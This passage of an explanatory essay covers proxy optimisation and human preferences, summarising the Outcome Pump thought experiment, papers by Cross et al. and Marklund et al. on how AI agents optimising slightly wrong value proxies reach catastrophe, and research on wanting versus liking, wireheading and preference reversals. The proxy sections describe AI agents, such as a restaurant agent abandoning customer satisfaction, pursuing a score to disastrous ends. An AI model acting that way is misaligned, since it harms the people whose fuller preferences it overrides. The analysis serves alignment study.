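Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007) gives the best-known example. It describes an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting the world until the outcome its user specified occurs. The user's mother is inside a burning building. He wants her out, so he sets the machine to make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes, killing her and hurling her body away from the building.

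The user could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries. He could rule those out too, but other disasters would still be possible. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish-granting device is safe only if it applies all the standards the user would use to judge the result.

The woman lost her rest because two preferences drew on the same limited supply, but this harm arises because the machine searches every way of moving the mother's body away from the building, including ways that kill her. Her life and her distance from the fire don't compete for a limited supply. They go together in nearly every rescue the user could picture, because a firefighter who carries her out improves both, so distance seemed to be a good measure.

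The woman scored her options by hours of writing without an urge to stop, and she was imagining a quieter evening when she chose that score. A wide enough search, unlike a trial of three desks, would also find a crisis at work that frightened her into staying at her desk, or a quarrel with the friends whose calls tempt her away from it. The Outcome Pump is a thought experiment about a perfect search, so it shows that such options can score highest, but not how often they would.

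### One mistake is enough, if it is the wrong one

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks how accurate a proxy has to be to rule out disasters of this kind. It represents what humans value by a function *f* and what an AI agent values by another function, *g*. Researchers can train the agent until *g* resembles *f* to some standard, and the agent then optimises the world for *g*.

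An optimiser here is something that changes the probabilities of different states. At zero strength it leaves them unchanged. As its strength grows, the expected value of the proxy *g* never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where *g* is as high as possible or arbitrarily close to it. The proxy is catastrophic for *f* if, for every optimiser and every set of starting probabilities, the expected value of *f* falls in the limit to the lowest value *f* has anywhere. It is η-catastrophic, a weaker condition, if the expected value of *f* always ends at or below a chosen level η.

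Their Theorem 4.1 covers a world with a finite number of states, each worth between 0 and 1. Training guarantees that the proxy *g* differs from human values *f* in at most a fraction β of the states. The theorem assumes that humans value some states more than others but regard none as perfect, so *f* is always below 1. A catastrophic proxy can then meet the standard if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. Any standard that permits even one mistake therefore permits a catastrophic one, because *g* can match *f* everywhere except in the state humans consider worst, which it assigns a 1.

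Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where two trains approach two switches. Letting both trains go straight is best, turning one wastes time, and turning both causes a crash.

| Setting of the switches | Value to humans | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
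| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states. The Boltzmann optimiser, one of the paper's optimisers, shows how the damage depends on strength. It multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k × score), where *k* is the strength, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With four equally likely states, the expected value to humans is 0.50 when *k* is 0. When *k* is 10, the expected value falls to 0.26 and the chance of a crash is 70%. When *k* is 50, it falls to 0.006 and a crash is almost certain.

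With more switches, the standard becomes impossible to meet in practice, because the agent would have to be right about every setting, and ten switches have 1,024. If humans regard some states as perfect, and *f* takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all the perfect states and at least one other. People who are easier to please are therefore safer. A proxy has to be wrong about more states to be catastrophic for someone who would be delighted with any of a hundred different weeks than for someone who wants one particular week.

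No standard of this type is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy in a world that varies continuously. Cross and colleagues assume that training guarantees that *g* rarely differs from *f* by more than a small tolerance. However small the tolerance and however rare the exceptions, they can still build a catastrophic proxy by adding a narrow spike to *f* at its lowest point.

These theorems prove only that a bad proxy exists among those that pass the test, not that a typical one is bad or that anyone would come up with a bad one by accident. Cross and colleagues describe the spiked function as not particularly natural and expect most natural proxies that meet a strong standard to agree well with human values. Estimating the chance of catastrophe would require assumptions about how proxies arise, which their model doesn't include.

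The railway example shows how much those assumptions matter. Suppose the agent is wrong about exactly one state, chosen at random, and gives it a random score between 0 and 1. The result is catastrophic only if that state is the crash and its score is above 0.9. This happens one time in 40, even though the theorem fully applies.

A wider search makes scoring mistakes more dangerous. If each disastrous option has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of mistakenly getting a score high enough to win, the chance that at least one wins is about 1% with 10 such options within reach and 63% with 1,000. The scoring is equally accurate in both cases, but the larger search has more opportunities to find an error, and because it picks the highest score, it favours errors that overrate an option.

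*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which virtually any fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent pursuing it is capable enough. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. A robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to achieve that goal.

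Marklund and colleagues describe a setting where the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing and the starting point is much better than that. This is a reasonable picture of everything a superintelligence could do to the planet, but it fits the woman's week less well. She can divide 12 hours in 55 ways, counting whole hours and at least 1 of each activity. Of the 54 alternatives to her starting week, 42 are worse, 10 are better and 2 are equally good, but none would take her below 2.30. Her choices become more like those in the setting as she widens her search to include drugs, jobs and cities.

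### Naming everything and weighing it wrongly

Completing an incomplete wish may not fix it. Neth had pointed out that a proxy can mention every attribute and still be too simple, for instance by giving equal weight to things that matter unequally. Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion and studied what they call tradeoff proxies, which rise with every attribute that humans care about but may set the wrong rate of exchange between them.

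Their result concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which you can't have more of one attribute without having less of another. When the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to humans. The woman's frontier is every week that uses all 12 hours, and its worst points include (10, 1, 1), which is worth 2.30 to her. So some score that rewards writing, rest and friendship must lead her to that week.

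Such a score can look very reasonable. Suppose she uses 1.01 × writing + rest + friends, which includes everything and weights it nearly equally. Her starting week scores 12.02, and the ten-hour week scores 12.10, the highest score available. The score doesn't account for the fact that her last remaining hours with friends are worth more to her than the ones she gives up first, so a 1% difference in weight is enough to put every spare hour into writing.

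Other weighting errors do much less harm. If she keeps the logarithms but doubles the weight on writing, she ends up at (6, 3, 3), which is still better than where she began. She ends up worse off only if she weights writing more than about 2.3 times as heavily as each of the others. Cross and colleagues' example, a restaurant run by an AI agent, is closer to the bad case. The agent aims to serve many meals and satisfy customers, and it has accurate data on both. Even so, some scores that rise with both are highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction completely.

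Naming everything does guarantee that the search wastes nothing. The woman's worst possible week, worth 0, has 1 hour of each activity and 9 hours of nothing, and no tradeoff proxy leads there. Cross and colleagues find that such a proxy can have the worst overall state as its goal only when the set of possible states has an unusual shape, which they consider possible but not very natural.

### When harm follows and when it doesn't

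These arguments depend largely on scarcity. The proof that omitted attributes fall to their minimums assumes that each one uses up something that could raise the score. Where an attribute doesn't, raising the score doesn't require lowering that attribute. For example, the woman may enjoy the view from her desk, and she won't lose it however hard she optimises for writing. She can also write more without giving up anything else she wants, as long as she has wasted hours to use or can leave her phone in the kitchen.

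For the damage to occur, the omitted attributes must also compete with the stated one, but some support it. Suppose the woman counts pages instead of hours, and that her pages equal her hours of writing multiplied by her hours of rest, because she writes badly when tired. To get the most pages, she would write for 5.5 hours, rest for 5.5 and see friends for 1. She would keep time for rest, but only because it gets her more pages. Time with friends adds no pages, so she would still end up at 3.41, below where she started.

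How far she goes depends on how hard she pursues her crude score. If she stops before 6.4 hours, because she is tired or the report is finished, pursuing it has done her good. This is why Cross et al. and Marklund et al. recommend limiting the optimiser. For pursuing the score to harm her, she must also care a good deal about the attributes it omits, and some people doubt that she does.

The harm in the Outcome Pump example doesn't depend on a shared resource, so it can occur without scarcity. It occurs when the highest-scoring option the search can reach does badly on something the score leaves out. When resources are fixed and the omitted attributes compete for them, a strong search will always end at such an option. Otherwise, it depends on which options exist, and a person who has pictured only a few of them is unlikely to know whether the highest-scoring one is harmful.

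## Wanting, liking and approving as separate targets

When the woman with the unfinished report says "I want to write this evening", she may mean that she feels a pull towards her desk (wanting), that she expects to enjoy writing (a forecast of liking), or that she judges on reflection that writing is the right way to spend the evening (approving). The difference matters for someone who worries about what her score leaves out, because she might decide to score her own wanting instead, expecting it to reflect everything she cares about.

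Suppose she rates four possible evenings from 0 to 10 in each respect.

| Evening | Wanting | Liking | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrolling through a feed designed to draw her in | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Dinner with friends | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Writing alone | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Writing in a café beside a friend | 5 | 8 | 8 |

She spends the evening on her phone if she maximises wanting, goes to dinner if she maximises liking, and writes alone if she maximises approving. She never chooses the café, although it scores within a point of the best evening for both liking and approving. If she cares about all three, the café is probably her best choice.

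Berridge and Aldridge use a finer division that comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, and decision utility is how much weight it has in their choice. Experienced utility is how good the outcome is when it happens, and remembered utility is how good it seems afterwards. A person can want something and then not enjoy it because their prediction was wrong. More surprisingly, Berridge and Aldridge claim that a person can still want something when they correctly predict they won't enjoy it. They treat this wanting as a form of decision utility that brain systems can amplify.

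*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) also distinguishes this pull from a conscious desire for a goal. The pull usually makes a conscious desire more urgent, but it can also draw someone towards something they do not consciously desire. Berridge bases this view largely on animal experiments.

### How experimenters separated wanting from liking

In the 1980s the dominant theory was that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food and drugs. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, recall that they believed it too. To test it, they needed a measure of pleasure that didn't depend on what an animal pursued, so they used facial reactions to tastes. Human infants lick their lips at something sweet and gape at something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar movements.

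*Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989) used these reactions to test two explanations of why rats stop eating and drinking when they lose dopamine. If the rats no longer enjoy food, they should show fewer signs of pleasure at sweet tastes. If sensations can't trigger movement without dopamine, the rats should react less to every taste, pleasant or unpleasant.

Robinson and Berridge describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in two brain regions, the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum, after injections of a neurotoxin. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own, and would have starved if left alone. But when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they showed the normal signs of pleasure. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, after which they gaped and shook their heads at it. A drug that makes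 food more palatable without acting on dopamine increased their signs of pleasure.

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed the literature and reported a new study of dopamine-depleted rats. They proposed that dopamine gives rewards "incentive salience", meaning that it makes them attract attention and pursuit. They concluded that dopamine is not responsible for the pleasure of a reward or for learning about it.

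If that is right, extra dopamine should make an animal pursue food more without enjoying it more. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues tested this on 12 mutant mice and 12 ordinary ones in *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher “Wanting” But Not “Liking” for Sweet Rewards* (2003). The mutants had 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine, which left them with 70% more dopamine outside their cells. In their home cages they ate 21% more than the ordinary mice and weighed about 6% more.

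The researchers then trained the mice to run down an alley to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal, moving the start back from 15 to 75 cm over several sessions. The mutants reached their fastest times by the tenth session, and the ordinary mice took two or three sessions longer. The mutants left the start sooner and went more directly to the food, but they did not run faster. They paused an average of 1.3 times per trial, compared with 15.2 for the ordinary mice, and turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5.

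To measure liking, Peciña and colleagues filmed the mice drinking sugar solutions of three strengths and counted movements such as rhythmic tongue protrusions and paw licking. Sweeter solutions produced more of these reactions in all the mice, which suggests the measure worked. The mutants reacted no more than the ordinary mice to the two weaker solutions, and slightly less to the strongest.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers did not rule out that the mutants simply learned faster, and once the ordinary mice had caught up, both groups took the same time to reach the food. A mutation also has many effects besides the intended one. Three of the mutants died when the researchers withheld food for 22 hours at a time, so in later training they withheld it for 8 hours.

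Experiments that change the brain for only a short time avoid some of these problems. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein studied rats that ate when a current passed through an electrode in the brain. The current did not increase the rats' signs of pleasure at sugar, as it should have if it worked by making food taste better. Peciña and colleagues compare their own result with this one and with the effects of injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens. The current and the amphetamine both increased wanting while slightly reducing liking.

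Robinson and Berridge describe a more extreme separation, which they call "wanting what hurts". A rat normally avoids an electrified rod after one or two shocks. But when experimenters paired each encounter with stimulation of the amygdala, a region that can activate the dopamine circuits, rats kept returning to touch the rod and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When experimenters paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the opposite effect.

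Liking can also change by itself. In *Dissecting components of reward*, Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge describe small "hotspots" in the brain where an injection can more than double a rat's signs of pleasure at the taste of sugar.

The evidence from people is less direct because it relies mostly on self-reports. According to Robinson and Berridge, drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting rewards. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who became addicted reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

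People can also fail to notice the pull. In another experiment the review describes, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Whether this reveals an unconscious preference is disputed, but it shows that a sincere "I don't want it" can be a poor guide to what someone will do.

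### What the experiments leave in dispute

Robinson and Berridge think there is now a consensus that dopamine's chief role in reward is to produce wanting, not liking. But the theory is their own, and some of the evidence doesn't fit it neatly.

*Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points to a conflict between two measures of pleasure in rats, licking and facial reactions. Rats drink in bursts of licks, and the bursts get smaller when experimenters dilute the sugar, so burst size seems to reflect how good the drink tastes. Raclopride, a drug that blocks some dopamine receptors, also makes the bursts smaller. This suggests that losing dopamine blunts pleasure, whereas the facial reactions suggest it doesn't. The measures may conflict because a rat has to keep licking to get the drink in the licking test, while the experimenter delivers it in the facial reaction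 test. Burst size could then reflect how much the rat wants to keep drinking as well as how much it likes the drink. If burst size measures pleasure alone, wanting and liking are harder to separate than Robinson and Berridge think.

*Putting desire on a budget* explains the pursuit differently. It cites experiments by Salamone and colleagues in which changes in dopamine didn't affect which food animals preferred when food was free, but more dopamine made them work harder for the better food when it took effort to get. On this account, the mutant mice may have run straight to the cereal because they minded the effort less, rather than because they felt more attracted to it. Pursuit can still increase without pleasure, so the distinction between wanting and liking holds.

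According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, wanting and liking separate only as an exception. Wanting normally depends on how rewarding something is, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine or illnesses such as addiction. If so, the woman can usually assume that she will get some enjoyment from what attracts her. She has less reason to assume this if she changes her motivation with a drug or an electrode, because that is the kind of interference that produces the exceptions.

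Wanting is also an easier target than liking. Berridge and Robinson (2016), in *Liking, Wanting and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, say that large and robust brain systems generate wanting, while smaller and more fragile ones generate liking. Someone who tries many changes to her brain and keeps the one that makes her work longest is therefore more likely to increase her wanting than her liking.

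### Alexander's explanation by reinforcement

Scott Alexander brought this research to LessWrong in 2010 in "Are wireheads happy?", one of the posts that Vladimir_Nesov and colleagues list. He added examples from his own life. He had loved every moment of writing a novel, but never got past the second chapter because he couldn't make himself sit down and start. After eating one Pringle, by contrast, he wanted the next far more, although he thought they tasted no better than before.

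Alexander used the distinction to argue against revealed preference, the economists' idea that people's choices show what they really prefer. Suppose a man works long hours, buys an iPhone and has no time for his family. An economist might conclude that he values the iPhone more than his family, even if he says otherwise. Alexander replied that the man may enjoy his family more but be more strongly motivated to work, so what he says about his family could be true.

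A reader objected that Alexander had confused two meanings of "utility", and Alexander accepted the criticism. In decision theory, utility is a number that represents someone's choices, while in ethics it usually means pleasure or what is good for people. The rat experiments don't refute decision theory, which can describe anyone who chooses consistently, whether or not she enjoys what she chooses. But they do weaken the inference from what someone chooses to what would make her happy.

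In 2011 Alexander tried another explanation for the gap between wanting and liking. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* starts from reinforcement, in which rewarding a behavior makes an animal more likely to repeat it. He proposes that liking is how reinforcement feels and wanting is how motivation feels. The two usually go together because people become motivated to repeat what has rewarded them, but several features of reinforcement can separate them.

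Context is one reason people may not want something they would like. People who have enjoyed popcorn at the cinema learn to want it there, but may not want it at a car dealership, even though they would like it just as much. Alexander never wants pizza for breakfast because he has never had it then, but he expects he would enjoy it.

Occasional rewards can keep people doing something they mostly dislike. A beginner at golf plays badly and berates himself at nearly every hole, but every so often he plays one well and thinks he has improved. A gambler may dislike losing money but stay at the slot machine in case the next pull wins.

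People also give too much weight to the next few seconds. Someone may know they would enjoy a great novel more than a book of jokes and still pick up the jokes, because the novel takes a few pages to get into and the jokes are funny at once. This would explain Alexander's unfinished novel, and perhaps the woman's report, if the unpleasant part is the first minute at the desk.

Alexander warns that formal research doesn't take this view and treats wanting and liking as two systems with different evolutionary designs. The animal experiments give good reason to keep this distinction. The dopamine-depleted rats still enjoyed sugar and could learn about tastes, but they pursued nothing. The rats at the electrified rod kept returning to something that hurt them. Robinson and Berridge report that the brain stimulation doesn't increase liking, which counts against the objection that the stimulation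 was itself the reward.

Still, some of what Robinson and Berridge report supports Alexander's mechanisms. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that always does, much as the gambler is drawn to the machine. Craving also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave cigarettes on a long flight until it is nearly over. Reinforcement may therefore explain much about when people feel a pull, while the dopamine system produces the pull itself.

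The explanation affects what the woman should do. If she enjoys writing and dreads only the first minute, she could leave the document open at a half-finished sentence. A drug that made the whole activity more compelling would change far more than she needs.

Alexander went further and concluded that talk of preferences isn't very useful when motivation varies so much with circumstances. Nesov replied that people still have to form a specific idea of the future they want to bring about, even if their psychology doesn't contain one. Even if the woman knows what moves her on Tuesday, she still has to decide which of her motives to follow.

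### Approving

In another post from 2011, "Approving reinforces low-effort behaviors", Alexander added approving as a third category, alongside wanting and liking. It covers thoughts and desires that fit a person's idea of who they are. A smoker may want a cigarette, enjoy it and still wish they didn't smoke. A rat can also want sugar and like it, but unlike a person, it presumably doesn't consider whether it ought to want sugar.

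Wanting, liking and approving can each be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. A woman might approve of writing and like it once she has begun, but not want to start. She might approve of visiting a tedious uncle, but neither want to go nor like being there. Late at night she might want to look at her phone, even though she doesn't like it much or approve of it.

Alexander also tries to explain why people approve of many things they never do. Thinking that one ought to exercise takes almost no effort, so a small reward, such as feeling like a good person, is enough to reinforce the thought. Exercising takes far more effort, so the same reward isn't enough to reinforce it.

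If he is right, approval isn't automatically a better guide to what someone cares about than desire or pleasure. Berridge gives another reason for caution. When people explain their feelings, they sometimes construct an account of what they think they should feel, and this can lead them away from their immediate reactions. The woman may ask herself what she really wants and answer with what a diligent person would want. If she then filled every evening with things she approved of, she could dislike her week.

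Approving has one advantage over wanting and liking, because a person can consider both when she decides what she approves of. She can approve of an evening because she will enjoy it, or decide that a task isn't worth the struggle of starting. Her approval is close to a full preference when she weighs everything in this way, but if she considers only what she admires, it is another partial measure of what she prefers.

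Maximising liking can leave a person's wants unsatisfied, even without an electrode. Two readers of Alexander's 2010 post described opposite responses to research on happiness. One thought that following its advice would mean more long walks, meditation and peaceful hobbies, and fewer strenuous goals such as a demanding career or raising children. This reader expected to like such a life but didn't want it, and chose to pursue what they wanted. The other had followed the advice and felt much happier, but constantly struggled against wanting other things. These are only two comments, but they show that someone can understand the difference between wanting and liking and still be unable to satisfy both.

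### Wireheading

The struggle would end if a device could supply the pleasure or remove the competing desires. Wireheading, which sends an electric current into the brain, is the extreme case because the current bypasses everything that normally produces a reward. The idea comes from experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner began in the 1950s, in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Some of Olds's rats kept pressing until they collapsed.

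Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, gave a few patients portable stimulators with several buttons, each connected to an electrode in a different part of the brain. In a 1963 paper he described a man with narcolepsy who favoured one button. The man said it felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one. He said he pressed the button, sometimes frantically, to try to get there. Another man, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him feel he was about to recall a memory. He kept trying to bring the memory into focus but never could.

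In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described the clearest case of neglect, a woman with chronic pain. Her doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve the pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst point she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, but she soon demanded it back.

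Her pleas suggest that she badly wanted the stimulation but disapproved of it. It is harder to tell how much she liked it, since it was partly pleasant and also relieved pain. Heath's patients are also hard to interpret. The man with epilepsy seems to have been pursuing a memory more than pleasure, while the man with narcolepsy described a good feeling and a frustrating pull.

These cases can't show much about what wireheading would do to people in general. The patients were few and seriously ill, and doctors are more likely to publish a dramatic case than an uneventful one. Nobody measured pleasure separately from the urge to press. Heath also used brain stimulation to try to change a gay man's sexual orientation, and patients of a doctor with such aims may have told him what he hoped to hear. He later told an interviewer that people who feel good don't stimulate themselves constantly, unlike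 Olds's rats, and that the current has a big effect only when people are depressed. The case of the woman with chronic pain shows that a person can come to use a device compulsively, but not how often this would happen.

Alexander concludes that wireheads may not be happy. Pressing a lever is evidence of wanting. If an electrode acts only on the circuits for wanting, its user could become desperate to keep the current on without enjoying it. Someone who had wished for pleasure would then lose her other pursuits without getting any.

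This objection applies to electrodes in the wrong place. One of Alexander's readers expected future technology to produce love, tranquillity and a sense of accomplishment as well as simple pleasure. If a device could do this safely for a lifetime, a person who cares only about pleasure would lose nothing by using it. In the terms of the proxy models, her score includes every attribute that matters to her. Friendship and work might fall to their minimum, but she valued them only for the pleasure, and the device gives her more of it. She would still need food and medical care to stay alive and keep feeling pleasure.

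Defenders of wireheading have also argued that more people would accept it than think they would. Someone offered a small improvement in their mood would probably take it, and then the next one, until they were one step away from being a wirehead and could see that the last step was worth taking. On this view, people who refuse at the start are mistaken about what wireheading is like. One participant in the discussion replied that he would have far less objection to being almost maximally happy nearly all the time if he could still do different things and feel motivated to do them. He objected to simply existing and doing nothing else. For him, the harm begins with the step that takes away his motivation, even if that step would make him happier.

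## Whether there is a fuller preference to damage, and which preference judges the result

The example assigned the woman's weeks values such as 3.91 and 2.30. A real person may not have such numbers, or even a settled ranking. If she ranks two weeks one way when she chooses between them and the opposite way when she rates each by itself, it isn't clear which preference she could damage by pursuing a simple wish.

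### The same bets, ranked both ways

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) produced this kind of contradiction with pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier one gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94.

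Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced the bets one at a time. In the first experiment, 173 male students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

| Experiment | Participants | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
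|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 42.5% of pairs | 3.1% of pairs |
| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Real payouts, selling prices | 14 | 32.1% | 4.8% |

If people had fixed preferences and just reported them carelessly, the two kinds of contradiction should have been about equally common. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern either. In the first experiment, students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was about 3 whether or not they later contradicted themselves.

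Participants in the third experiment had several chances to correct mistakes. They played the bets for money, answered each question three times, and heard their first two answers before giving the last. Eleven of the 14 still contradicted themselves at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price an attractive bet start from the prize and don't reduce it enough to allow for the odds. People who choose between two bets have no such starting point and can compare the odds directly.

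In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a safer bet over a riskier one three times, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the riskier one at 500, 650 and finally 550. An experimenter could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and buy that back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed the 11 participants who had contradicted themselves. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about a scheme like this. The other two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt about the bets.

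Later studies have found the same pattern. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reported an extended replication in Las Vegas, outside the college laboratory. *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk are Accompanied by Changes in Attention to Different Attributes* (Kim, Seligman and Kable, 2012) found that in 66% of pairs, people chose the safer bet both times they saw the pair, yet they bid more for the riskier bet in 61%.

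López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, tested whether people contradict themselves because they have forgotten one bet by the time they price the other. Participants who kept a written record of the bets and their answers contradicted themselves more often than those without records, although the records should have reduced the contradictions. People with records chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher 19% of the time, even though they could say that they were indifferent.

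Preference reversals also occur without money or gambling. In three studies with 500 people, Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, had participants compare the ethics of two treatments, one more effective and the other giving patients a better quality of life. Participants gave effectiveness more priority when they adjusted one treatment to match the other than when they chose between the two or rated them.

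Slovic's *The construction of preference* describes the view, which came out of this research, that people often construct their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already had. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they construct them from reasons and values. If so, the woman could care about her friends and her work without having a fixed rate at which she would trade one for the other.

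### How far the scepticism reaches

The classic experiments used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs, where a small change in attention can change the answer. They aren't evidence that people would contradict themselves about whether $100 is better than $1. Similarly, the woman might choose her starting week over one with 6 hours of writing, and then rate the six-hour week higher, because their values, 3.91 and 3.99, are so close. There may be no fact about which she prefers. But she could still reject the ten-hour week, worth 2.30, however she was asked.

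Such a clear ranking is enough for Neth's account of harm. If she prefers her present life to any life with almost no friends, whether she is choosing between them, rating each one separately or thinking about it a month later, then she has a preference that pursuing her wish could damage. If her answer changes with the method, then whether she harmed herself also depends on which method is used.

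Lichtenstein and Slovic don't call the behaviour irrational. Pricing a bet roughly saves effort and may lead to results close to the best available, provided that nobody has designed the situation to exploit the shortcut. The shortcut becomes less safe when a person turns one of her own answers into a score, because a strong search for high scores will find the options it overrates.

Alexander went further in his scepticism about preferences, comparing a dieter with a boy who wants to be an astronaut. The dieter feels an urge to eat the cookie in front of him, but he wouldn't press a button to teleport a cookie from a shop into his stomach, and he would gladly press one that removed the urge. The boy would press a button that made him an astronaut and refuse one that removed his ambition, because without it he would never go to space. Alexander thought that only the boy has something close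 to a genuine preference, and that even conscious preferences often have little effect on daily life. People describe one another as pursuing goals largely because this makes behaviour easier to predict, much as a player predicts a computer opponent's moves by assuming that it wants to win.

A reader replied that someone who craves heroin invents new ways to get it as well as repeating old habits, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. Alexander conceded that his model was too simple. The buttons still distinguish between two things the woman might say she wants. She would press a button that removed her urge to stop writing, but probably not one that removed her wish to see her friends.

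Nesov replied to Alexander that people must still form an idea of the future they want to bring about. This applies even if the sceptics are right about psychology, because the woman has to do something with her 12 hours. If she has no ranking of weeks, she must work one out, and she can do this well or badly. Scepticism about her full preference also gives her no reason to trust the simple wish, because she constructed that too, by imagining one Tuesday evening.

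### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

An observer who ignores what she says cannot work out her preferences from what she does without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those values into behaviour. Her behaviour is a policy π, a rule that specifies what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together explain her behaviour if p(R) = π.

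Every possible reward function then fits, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway. Suppose the woman gets up from her desk after half an hour. She may value rest more than the report and be acting sensibly. She may value the report more and be giving in to an urge. She may value nothing and be following a routine. Or she may want the opposite of everything she seems to pursue, and choose badly every time. All four explanations can predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life.

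Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an explanation, and they find that three absurd ones are about as simple as possible:

- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She assigns 1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate value.
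- She assigns −1 to whatever she actually does and 0 to everything else, and always takes the action with the lowest.

Each of these needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A believable account is probably longer, because it also has to specify her biases, including how strong each is and when it operates. Even if someone finds a believable account, reversing both the values and the planner gives another that is almost equally simple, in which she values the exact opposite, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between them.

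The proof assumes the observer knows her behaviour and surroundings perfectly, so watching her for longer wouldn't help. The result depends on making no assumption about how rational she is. The proof also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which any chosen explanation is short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that believable accounts are more complex, and they support this with informal arguments. One is that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within the same person.

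Asking the woman what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it an observer has to assume that she is usually sincere and knows something about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is acting against their own interests.

The result therefore shows that anyone who says she damaged her preferences is also assuming which of her actions were mistakes. An economist who assumes that she made none will conclude that she wanted the week she chose. The result doesn't show that she has no preference.

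### The conscious mind and its rivals

The economist Bryan Caplan takes a similar position, arguing that much talk of poor self-control is a way of sounding respectable. A man who loses his family through drinking may really prefer alcohol, but he gets more sympathy by saying that he was a fool. Alexander's 2009 *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* calls this the Cynic's Theory and contrasts it with the Naive Theory, which holds that the man really wants to stop but something unconscious takes over his actions.

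Alexander thought the two theories described the same facts. In both, the conscious mind determines what the man says and the unconscious mind determines what he does. They differ only over which mind has the "real" preference. Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it can reason, respond to morality and have experiences. He also pointed out that people who procrastinate try techniques for stopping without telling anyone, which would make little sense if their aim were to win sympathy.

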